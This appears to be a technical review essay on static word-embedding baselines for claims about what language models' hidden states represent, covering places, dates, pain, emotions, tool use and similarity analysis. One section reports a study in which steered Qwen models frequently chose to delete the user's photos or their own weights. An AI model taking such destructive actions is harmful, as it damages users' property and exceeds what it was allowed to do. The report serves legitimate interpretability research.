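On year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama in R². On coordinates, they match Pythia's R², but Pythia's median error is half as large as theirs. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can lower it as much as many moderate errors. Pythia probably locates most places fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about many places.

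The entity vectors are given each entity's identity, and they also have the advantage of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can support this level of decoding, not as a fair competitor. The 89% of places and 63% of people that have an entity vector are also easier for every method to decode, including the language models.

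His comparison leaves out the largest models. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored higher on all six of the original lists. Larger models might represent where a place is within its country as well as which country it is in, but nobody has yet run the oracles and within-country tests on them and on static vectors together.

### Removing what static vectors can predict

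Two representations can score similarly while relying on different information. To find out how much Llama's score depends on information that static vectors share, Barenholtz split the hidden states in two. If S holds the static vectors and A the hidden states, he fitted a linear map B from S to A on the training names and wrote

$$A=SB+(A-SB)$$

The hidden states are split into the part that static vectors predict and the remainder. A new probe on the remainder measures how much decodable information is left. The static part accounted for a third or less of the variance in the hidden states. Removing it lowered Llama's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death.

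Removing any third of the variance in the hidden states might lower the scores this much, so he ran two controls. One removed random directions that held the same share of the variance. The other repeated the procedure after assigning the static vectors to the wrong names. Neither changed the scores much, so the drop depends on the information the static vectors contain about each name.

This result could still arise simply because both representations encode the country. Barenholtz therefore removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, and then any remaining structure that static vectors could predict.

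| Removed from Llama-2-7B's hidden states | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and further static structure | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

Removing the country eliminates almost all of R², as the oracle would suggest, but the correlation within countries rises from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude. This is probably because nearly all the variance is between countries, so fitting the original probe mostly separates countries, while a probe fitted after the removal can reduce its error only by ordering places within them. Llama's hidden states therefore contain more information about local geography than the original correlation of 0.35 suggests. Static vectors might also improve if the country were removed, but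 the study reports this test only for the language models.

Static vectors account for some of this local geography, since removing their further structure lowers the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining correlations are some of the study's better evidence that Llama holds geographic information beyond what country membership and averaged word vectors provide. Entity vectors or a nonlinear map might explain more of them.

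### Held-out continents and periods

With a random split, the probe trains on places from every continent. Holding out a whole continent tests whether the hidden states contain a coordinate system that extends to unseen regions. R² can be negative here because the probe's predictions can be worse than predicting the mean for every item.

| Test | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
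| Latitude, continents held out | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude, continents held out | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death, periods held out | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

All four failed on held-out continents. When the Americas were missing from training, the median error in longitude was between 142 and 153 degrees, roughly the difference between Chicago and Tehran. Entity vectors failed too, with −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. These failures are compatible with the better results that Gurnee and Tegmark obtained with held-out countries, because a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data with similar languages and histories, while a missing continent does not. Static vectors might also place a missing country near its neighbours, but Barenholtz held out only continents.

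The language models have a clearer advantage on dates. When a probe was trained without people who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error on those people was 97 years with Llama and 183 with GloVe. Llama's overall R² was low, at 0.19, but the static vectors had negative R² values, including −0.27 for the entity vectors, which means they did worse than predicting the mean.

### Recent studies without a static baseline

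Work on space and time has continued without this comparison. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used models that return a single vector for a whole text. They built a time axis by subtracting the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, and ranked the remaining texts by their cosine with that axis. On State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the best model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.8 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. For places, the projections correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94.

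Their main control, which draws the early and late texts at random, shows that the axis needs real dates but not that it needs more than vocabulary. Presidents talk about different wars, programmes and opponents in different decades, so averaged static vectors might also sort the speeches well. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that drifting topics and jargon could explain the signal. Consistent with this, an axis built from one stretch of news ordered the days within it but not earlier or later days. Their method also placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, which the researchers attribute to its replicas around the world or to the ordinary words *statue* and *liberty*. They report that the time signal remains when they mask years, events and people's names, but these results are preliminary, and masking leaves most of the period's vocabulary in place.

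In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the positions of objects within a scene. Their prompts describe arrangements such as a cup above a table, and their probes decoded the spatial relation from the hidden states of Llama-3.2 almost perfectly. The methods section compares linear with nonlinear probes but describes no static or untrained baseline.

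Such a baseline would probably pass the main tests. The prompt contains the word *above*, so an average of static vectors would reveal the relation too. Tehenan and colleagues also report that, after reduction to a few dimensions, the vector for "above and right" points in nearly the same direction as the sum of the vectors for *above* and *right*. An average of static vectors almost automatically has this property, because averaging adds the vectors for the two words. A better test would be to decode which object is on top, since averages ignore word order.

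### A direction for pain

Static vectors can also be a baseline for claims about feelings. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain rather than general unpleasantness. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, along with control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events and harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. One version of the dataset uses rigid templates and the other uses natural language. Every sentence ends with "I feel:".

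The pain direction is the average hidden state for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, with the main directions of variation among the control sentences removed. In 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, this direction separated pain from controls in natural sentences with a held-out AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned models.

Barenholtz applied the same procedure to averaged static vectors. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 on natural sentences and 0.77 to 0.80 on templates, where the language models reached 0.85 to 0.94. An earlier independent review found that keyword classifiers reached at most 0.73. Its conclusion that the separation was not lexical was too strong, because static vectors capture related words that a keyword count misses.

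The language models outperform static vectors by a wider margin when the test material differs from the sentences that define the direction. With static vectors, the direction from natural sentences only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), and the direction from templates did not separate them at all. The language models separated them in every case.

Another claim was that the pain direction differs from fear and negative emotion, because its cosines with them are low. Those cosines depend on how the pain direction is constructed. Suppose one number measures how unpleasant a sentence is and another measures how much it is about being hurt. Relative to neutral sentences, pain might be (2, 1) and fear (2, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.89. But the procedure subtracts controls that are also unpleasant, then removes the directions in which the controls vary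 most. If this deletes the first number, pain becomes (0, 1) and its cosine with fear is 0.

Tagliabue and colleagues found this effect in their own data. The average cosine between pain and fear was 0.12 with the original method but 0.58 when they measured both directions against neutral sentences. Barenholtz found the same shift in static vectors, where the cosine rose from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61. The overlap between pain and sadness, however, was 0.38 in the language models and only 0.10 to 0.19 in static vectors.

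### Whose pain the direction tracks

Tagliabue and colleagues replied to the static results in a new version of their paper, dated October 31, 2026. They accept that static vectors can separate pain sentences from controls, but argue that this only requires distinguishing the meanings of two sets of sentences. They then tested whether static vectors share the pain direction's other properties. The most important test used 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, gaslights or threatens the model, and in others the user describes their own suffering. The table gives average positions along the pain direction in standard deviations, except in the first two rows.

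| | 25 language models | GloVe (300 dimensions) | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out AUROC, natural sentences | 0.91–1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cosine between the directions from templates and natural sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Suffering of the user | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Pain sentences in the first person | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
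| Pain sentences in the third person | −0.07 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

In the language models, harm to the model scores 1.03 above the user's suffering. In static vectors the gap is at most 0.30, and it reverses with fastText. The language models also respond much less to pain sentences about someone else, while GloVe responds more. The language models clearly do better here, and the difference is one of kind, because their direction depends on who is in pain.

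The experiment supports the conclusion that averages of word vectors cannot account for these properties, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that word statistics alone cannot. "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" have almost the same average, so the baseline can hardly represent who is insulting whom. A method that learned associations between short phrases could use the difference, but neither study tested one.

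It is also unclear whose pain the direction tracks. When the users in the conversations aimed the same insults at themselves, the score lost about half of its height above neutral conversations, so wording doesn't fully explain it. But the gap stayed almost as large (0.98) when the researchers swapped the roles and read the hidden state where the user was about to reply. It also remained when the character about to speak was a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When the same lines came from a character in a book, it shrank to about half. Tagliabue and colleagues consider these results consistent with a direction that tracks whoever speaks next, though they regard the tests as exploratory. Such a direction would carry information about the conversation that static averages lack, but that information would not be specific to the model itself.

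### Emotions in stories that do not name them

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for emotions that generalise across contexts and influence what it writes. They call these functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything. They derived the directions from stories about characters who experience an emotion, and forbade the story writer to use the emotion's name or its synonyms so that the directions would capture the concept and not the word.

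According to Barenholtz, this ban leaves most of an emotion's vocabulary in place. One original example for *desperate* describes a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The word *desperate* never appears, but words about arrest, unemployment and separation often occur near it in other texts, so their static vectors are already similar to the vector for *desperate*.

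The original stories are not public, so he used a replication set covering 12 emotions, which a different model wrote under the same instructions. He built a direction for each emotion from stories on some topics and tested it on stories on other topics. He built a second set of directions using only the static vector of each emotion's name.

| Static vectors | Direction from stories: AUROC | Right emotion out of 12 | Direction from the name alone: AUROC | Right emotion out of 12 |
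|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% | 0.75 | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| FastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

Always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11% of the time. The static vector for the word *desperate* picks out many stories about desperation that do not contain the word. Banning the word from the stories therefore does not separate the concept from word association, because the stories still contain other words associated with it.

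The effect also appears outside stories written under a ban. Barenholtz repeated the test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and the mean AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed about a quarter of the comments, all those that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, and the score fell by only about 0.01.

These experiments used neither the original stories nor Claude's hidden states, so they do not show how far Claude is ahead of the baseline. They do show that successful decoding under the ban is weak evidence for anything beyond association. Association is a less likely explanation for the original study's results on scenarios that keep the wording nearly constant and vary a single quantity that should make the situation more or less serious. Averaged word vectors barely change between these versions, so a direction whose responses follow the order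 of seriousness depends on more than the list of words.

### Experiments that change the model

Static vectors produce no text or choices, so they cannot be a baseline for experiments that alter a model's hidden states and record the effect on its output. All three original studies include such experiments.

Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. A good probe score is no evidence that a model uses the information the probe decodes, but changing the neuron's value tests whether it does.

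Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the hidden states while the models completed neutral sentences about forms and drawers. All 25 models began to write about feeling lost, then about feeling worthless, until their output became repetitive. In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 models, first fine-tuned not to deny having feelings, had to press one of two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive option when the researchers added different directions of equal length.

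| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The random directions serve as a baseline, as random vectors do in decoding, and they rule out the idea that any disturbance of this size would produce the same behaviour. However, the behaviour does not look much like an attempt to escape pain. The steered model pressed a free button described as relieving its pain 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as both answers on about half of the prompts. At half the steering strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times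 the strength, they depended on which button came first.

Without steering, the direction seems to have little effect in these tests. The model never chose to delete the photos after any of the 140 conversations in which the user had mistreated it, although the direction was active in them. Removing the direction left the replies of 24 of the 25 models essentially unchanged. The researchers caution that these models show no distress to begin with, so removing the direction could change little.

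Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, not whether it represents more than word association. A direction that represented only the vocabulary of failure and shame could also push a model towards writing about failure. The button choices are harder to explain by vocabulary, because the model only had to name a button. A study could connect the two kinds of evidence by splitting a steering direction as Barenholtz split the hidden states, then steering separately with the part that static vectors predict and with the remainder, but none of these studies has done this.

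### Requests with misleading wording

A representation that contains only word associations should do badly on requests whose wording usually goes with a different answer. *Structured but Silent*, an October 2026 study of tool use, tests this with such requests. Its probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking.

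One misleading request says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked that each had a clear answer and a misleading cue. The researchers fixed the final set of 220 before running any method on it, so they did not select requests that happened to fool the baselines. The table shows accuracy on the property that each request was meant to disguise, and the last column shows how often all three predictions were right.

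| Method | Outside information | Calculation | Change in the world | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61% | 44% | 79% | 39% |
| Word and character sequences | 65% | 44% | 77% | 36% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 56% | 56% | 75% | 37% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 67% | 97% | 60% |

Probes on other models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, got all three right for 58 to 62% of the requests. The comparison with E5 is the most demanding because E5 is also a trained network that reads words in context. On ordinary requests, the baselines had scored 83 to 86% and the probes 93 to 95%, so misleading wording widened the gap from roughly 10 points to more than 20.

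The wording also affected the probes, whose accuracy fell by about a third. They did best at identifying whether a request would change the world. The study labels a request this way if it contains an explicit verb for doing so, so a probe can get the label right by recognising which verb is the actual instruction. This requires more than counting words, but it may not require understanding the request's consequences.

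The study did not include averaged static vectors, and its subject has little to do with maps or emotions. Barenholtz recommends the same kind of test for places and dates, using items whose real location or date differs from what their names suggest, but his own experiments do not include one.

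## Similarity comparisons with FastText, Word2Vec and GloVe as the reference

Static embeddings can also serve as the baseline in representational similarity analysis. Suppose the similarity matrix from a model's answers in a word-association task correlates with the one from its hidden states. If FastText's matrix correlates with the hidden states equally well, the match with the answers is no evidence of anything beyond word association. To support a stronger claim, the answers' correlation must therefore exceed that of the static embeddings, which depends on choices that have little to do with the model.

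### Two association tasks and five references

Schiekiera and colleagues asked how much of a model's internal similarity structure a researcher could recover from its answers alone. They gave eight instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks from psychology using the same 5,000 nouns, for a total of 17.5 million trials.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue such as *dog* and chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16. For each cue, the researchers randomly divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so every noun was a candidate exactly once. In the free-association task, the model produced five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue. For each task, they recorded how often the model gave each word for a cue as a row of counts. They weighted the counts by PMI, set negative values to zero, and used the cosine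 between two rows as the similarity of the two cues. *Dog* and *wolf* get a high similarity if the model tends to give the same words for both.

They then correlated these matrices and three others with the hidden-state similarities in every layer. The consensus is the similarity matrix averaged over all layers of the seven other models.

| Reference | Mean correlation | Shared variance | Hidden states averaged over 50 sentences | Hidden states from a single prompt |
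|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 55% | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 18% | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 4% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Free association has a correlation of 0.18, slightly below that of FastText, a separate system that never processed the prompts. Without this comparison, 0.18 might look like modest evidence that the task reflects a model's internal organisation. Forced choice is well above the baseline, with more than twice FastText's correlation.

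Free association does badly partly because its counts are sparse. A cue's 630 or so answers contain only about 22 different words on average, out of a total of 12,000 to 32,000 per model. Most pairs of cues therefore have few answers in common, and their similarity is close to zero whether they are slightly related or unrelated. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with every other noun, including distant ones. Compressing the free-association counts into fewer dimensions, which lets related answers count as partial matches, raised their correlation with the hidden states.

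BERT's low score is weak evidence about contextual models in general. The researchers put each noun after the words "This is a" and took BERT's final layer. They subtracted the mean vector from the hidden states of the eight models but describe no such step for BERT. A more recent model is thus not automatically a stricter reference than a static one. With only this BERT baseline, the score to beat would have been 0.11 instead of 0.20.

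### Neighbours against chance

The same study measured nearest-neighbour overlap. For 5,000 words, the overlap expected by chance is k/4,999. The last column of the table corrects for this with (overlap − chance)/(1 − chance), which makes almost no difference at k = 5.

| Reference | k = 5 | k = 200 | k = 200, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Consensus of the other models | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
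| Forced choice | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

At k = 5, FastText's overlap with the hidden states is about 150 times chance, but still less than one neighbour out of five. At k = 200, they share 42 neighbours, and 8 would be expected by chance, so the overlap is only about 5 times chance. Neither ratio measures how similar the representations are. Correcting for chance also shows that the rise in BERT's overlap from 0.16 to 0.19 comes entirely from the larger neighbourhoods.

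Comparing closest neighbours ranks the references differently than correlation does, so a floor computed with one measure can't be used for another. BERT's correlation is about half of FastText's, but it matches FastText on the closest neighbours. Free association reaches 0.18 at k = 5, almost as high as forced choice, which is consistent with the explanation that its counts capture strong associations and little else.

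### What a consensus of models can show

The consensus has an advantage over the other references because it is an average. If any two models' similarity matrices correlate at ρ, the average of *m* of them correlates with another model's matrix at

$$r=\frac{\sqrt m\,\rho}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

With seven other models, ρ = 0.60 would be enough to give 0.74, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each model. Averaging would also raise the correlation for static embeddings. If FastText, GloVe and Word2Vec each correlated at 0.20 with the hidden states and at 0.50 with one another, their average would correlate with the hidden states at about 0.24.

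Comparing a model with the consensus also tests a different claim than comparing it with FastText. FastText represents word association, so beating it is some evidence that a model has learned something more. The consensus contains whatever the other models learned, which could include a great deal of knowledge about the world. Beating the consensus shows that something is specific to one model, but a result that fails to beat it may still reflect knowledge that the other models share.

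The 0.74 also does not show that models converge on a single representation of reality, because these eight models processed the same nouns in the same prompts and probably learned from overlapping web text. Even between language and vision models, the calibrated scores of Gröger and colleagues clearly supported only convergence on nearest neighbours.

Forced-choice answers differ between models. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time on new cues, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. However, these differences could come from answering habits unrelated to the models' hidden states. Testing that requires comparing the answers with the hidden states.

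### Predicting similarities for new words

The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the hidden-state similarity of two words from the words' similarities in FastText, BERT, the consensus, forced choice and free association. They put 4,000 nouns in the training set and 1,000 in the test set, and formed pairs only within each set, so no test word appeared in training. They used 100,000 training pairs and all 499,500 test pairs. For the two behavioural measures, they used raw counts rather than PMI, because PMI depends on totals that would have included the test words.

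FastText, BERT and the consensus together predicted the test similarities with an average R² of 0.569, and adding both behavioural measures raised it to 0.587. The consensus alone has a correlation of 0.74, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.55, so nearly all of the 0.569 must come from it, with FastText and BERT adding only about 0.02. The regression therefore mainly tests what behaviour adds to the other models, and gives little evidence about what behaviour adds to word association.

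The reported gains in R² are inconsistent. Forced choice alone reportedly adds 0.022 and free association 0.002, but the two together add only 0.018. An extra predictor can slightly worsen predictions for new words, although this is unlikely to matter much with 100,000 training pairs and five predictors. Rounding accounts for at most 0.002 of the 0.006 difference. When the researchers repeated the analysis without subtracting the mean vector, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. R² rose by 0.010, from 0.493 to 0.503, while the separate gains were 0.004 and about zero. Averaging over different layers or conditions could produce such discrepancies.

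Every version of the gain is small, at 1 to 5% of the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. The gain also varies widely across the 32 combinations of model and extraction method. Behaviour added 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over sentences, and this combination alone contributes 0.005 to the average. Gains tended to be largest with this extraction method, where the consensus is a weaker predictor.

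### Partial correlation

A simpler way to ask whether forced choice matches the hidden states beyond FastText is a partial correlation. It removes from both matrices what a straight line can predict from FastText, then correlates the remainders. If *h* stands for the hidden states, *b* for behaviour and *f* for FastText, then

$$r_{hb\cdot f}=\frac{r_{hb}-r_{hf}\,r_{bf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hf}^2)(1-r_{bf}^2)}}$$

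Schiekiera and colleagues report r_hb = 0.43 and r_hf = 0.20, but not the correlation between forced choice and FastText. If that correlation is 0.30, the numerator is 0.43 − 0.06 = 0.37, the denominator is 0.93, and the partial correlation is 0.40. The table shows the partial correlation for other assumed values.

| Hidden states and FastText | Forced choice and FastText | Raw correlation | Partial correlation |
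|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

If FastText correlated at 0.60 with both, it would account for most of the match. With the reported 0.20, it can't. Whatever the missing correlation is, the partial correlation cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43^2-0.20^2}{1-0.20^2}}=0.39$$

The average correlations are thus enough to conclude that forced choice matches the hidden states beyond what this FastText matrix explains. But they also suggest that FastText is a weak control here, because controlling for a variable that shares 4% of its variance with the hidden states can't reduce any correlation with them by much.

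Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to image networks. Their reference is the similarity of the images' raw pixels. They subtract from each network's similarity matrix K the multiple of the pixel matrix K⁰ that fits it best,

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

and then compute CKA or RSA on what remains. In an example with 20 images, the first layers of two randomised networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair came out as more similar. The correction also helped CKA to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones in the early layers. In the last four of eight blocks, it made almost no difference.

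The randomised pair still had a similarity of 0.43 after a linear correction, even though Cui and colleagues knew the confounder exactly. Part of this may come from the bias of standard CKA on short lists. The remaining similarity is a reason for caution about substituting a FastText matrix for the pixels, because FastText is a much less exact measure of what it stands for.

### Why "beyond FastText" is not "beyond word association"

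Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem by simulating 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, the correlation was still 0.33 and highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the noisy control left a significant correlation 92% of the time.

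More data makes this error more likely, because the leftover correlation is real in the data and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. False positives occur 12% of the time in one of their scenarios with a noisy control and 30 observations, and 76% of the time in another with weaker correlations but 30,000 observations. With half a million word pairs, almost any leftover correlation would be statistically significant, so a small p-value after controlling for FastText is not evidence against word association.

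FastText is to word association roughly what the heat ratings are to temperature. Imagine an ideal measure of word association that accounts for the entire match between forced choice and the hidden states, correlating at 0.656 with each (0.656 × 0.656 = 0.43). If FastText correlates at 0.305 with the ideal measure, and its errors are unrelated to everything else, it correlates at 0.20 with both. Controlling for FastText then gives

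$$\frac{0.43-0.20\times0.20}{1-0.20^2}=0.41$$

The observed correlations would look like strong evidence for something beyond word association, even though controlling for the ideal measure would give a correlation of zero.

The same reasoning shows how poorly FastText would have to measure word association for word association to explain the whole 0.43 correlation between forced choice and the hidden states. If FastText correlates with the ideal measure at *q*, the hidden states correlate with the ideal measure at 0.20/*q*. This must be at least 0.43, because forced choice can't correlate with the ideal measure at more than 1, so *q* can be at most 0.47. If *q* is higher, forced choice and the hidden states share something that word association does not explain, at least under these assumptions. Two static embeddings with independent errors would correlate at *q*², so correlating their matrices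 would give a first estimate of *q*. That estimate would be too high if the embeddings made similar errors.

Retraining the same method shows that some of the error is random. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018) trained Word2Vec three times on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting vectors. On average, two runs shared only 4 of the 10 nearest neighbours of *international*, a nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.40. The overlap between a static embedding and a language model therefore has to be judged against the overlap between retrained copies of the static embedding, which can be well below 1.

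That corpus had only 28,000 sentences. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained FastText 128 times on shuffled copies of Wikipedia in several languages. Analogy scores ranged from 38.6% to 47.4% in Finnish, but only from 73.7% to 74.8% in English, whose Wikipedia is far larger. Random variation is therefore probably a minor part of the error for English vectors trained on billions of words, although a stable overall score can hide changes in individual neighbours. Most of the error is systematic. FastText gives each word one vector for all its senses and learns from a narrow window of neighbouring words, so it misses associations between phrases and across paragraphs.

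Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several measures of the same thing to estimate and correct for measurement error. A study of hidden states could use FastText, GloVe and Word2Vec as those measures. It would still miss any word association that all three leave out. Similarly, the averaged word vectors in Barenholtz's study lacked information about places that was present in static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles.

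### Static controls on agreement between models

Static embeddings can also serve as a control when researchers compare language models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 base models from six families. They inserted about 300 words into six templates, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving [word]", and computed debiased CKA between models at matching relative depths. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at nearly every depth.

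To test whether this agreement was a by-product of word statistics, they added two kinds of control. The first is the CKA between each language model and Word2Vec or GloVe. The second is the CKA between language models when the words of the templates are randomly shuffled, which keeps the tokens but destroys the meaning of the prompt.

Models agreed more with each other on real prompts than in either control at every layer, and the gap between real and scrambled prompts grew with depth. The paper plots the control scores but does not list them. It reports a rank-biserial correlation above 0.82 for each comparison, so a randomly chosen score with real prompts is higher than a randomly chosen control score at least 91% of the time. All differences had p-values below 0.0001.

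Hu and colleagues describe this as "ruling out surface-level lexical co-occurrence as an explanation", but the comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe does not support that. Language models could agree more with each other than with Word2Vec or GloVe because they measure word association more accurately. Suppose that every representation measured only word association, and that each language model correlated with the ideal measure at 0.9 and Word2Vec at 0.5. Two language models would then correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.45 with Word2Vec, although they shared nothing except word association. A more direct test would remove the static similarities from both models, as Cui and colleagues do with pixels, and measure the remaining agreement.

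The scrambled prompts are better evidence because they contain the same tokens as the real ones. The drop in agreement therefore shows that the agreement depends on coherent context, which static vectors don't use. The drop may also occur because jumbled text is unlike anything in the training data, and models may differ in how they respond to it.

The static scores also depended on the choice of words. Hu and colleagues divided the words into three groups by density, a word's average similarity to the others in Word2Vec. The models agreed most with Word2Vec and GloVe on the densest group (p < 0.0001), whereas density had no significant effect on agreement between models with scrambled prompts (p = 0.78). A likely reason is that unrelated words all have similarities near zero, which leaves little real variation for two representations to agree on. A list of unrelated words therefore gives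 a lower static baseline than a list with many related ones.

Changing the template shifts a word's hidden state, and Hu and colleagues' main claim is that models share the structure of these shifts. If two words shift in similar directions in one model, they tend to do so in another. Using about 1,000 words, the researchers predicted a held-out word's shift in a target model as a weighted average of the other words' shifts in that model, with weights based on how similar the words' shifts were in a different source model. The predictions beat both shuffled weights and random vectors, but neither baseline keeps any word association. The paper did not test weights taken from Word2Vec similarities, which could be a strong baseline because the size of a word's shift already correlates with its Word2Vec density at −0.22 to −0.32.

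### How long word identity persists

Schiekiera and colleagues leave out layer 0 because it reflects word identity, but later layers also retain some of it, so static baselines are relevant to them too. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe in each layer to recover the input token from its hidden state. They used Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered later, and dropped again near the end.

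A linear probe can miss information that is encoded non-linearly. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models in six languages and found that the identity of a word, such as *walk* in *walked*, is prominent in early layers but encoded increasingly non-linearly in deeper ones. Inflection, such as the past tense, remained linearly readable in all layers. The dip in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect a change in how information is encoded.

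Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words distort similarities. Each item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's words but changes the meaning. A layer succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Models failed this test at all depths, though less often in later layers. Failures were most common around the middle, where the probe recovered tokens least well. How easily a probe can read a word is therefore not a measure of how much that word affects similarity.

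The study has no static baseline, but its scores are easy to compare with chance and with what averaged static vectors could achieve. With three unrelated vectors, each pair is equally likely to be the closest, so chance is one third. Averaged static vectors can do much worse. They ignore word order, so a distractor that only rearranges the anchor's words is always the closest match. Getting any of these items right therefore requires more than averaged word association. The embedding models were nearly perfect on a set where the distractor changes a name, but did poorly when it changed attributes or relations.

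The same weakness affects tools that rely on hidden states. BERTScore rates a summary by how similar its contextual vectors are to those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on distractors that reused a document's vocabulary without summarising the document, and in 64% of cases the distractors scored at least as high as the real summary.

Word identity matters less for single nouns than for sentences. A random embedding gives each word its own vector, but the similarities between different words average zero, so identity alone adds nothing to RSA. Identity starts to matter when words share tokens, as *doorbell* and *doorstep* may share *door*.

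### What moves the floor

The FastText file that Schiekiera and colleagues used belongs to the set for 157 languages, which includes character sequences of length five. *Invoice* has five such pieces and *voice* has three, and they share two of them (*voice* and *oice* with the end-of-word mark). If each piece and each whole word had a random vector of the same length, and a word's vector were their sum, the cosine between the two words would be

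$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{6\times4}}=0.41$$

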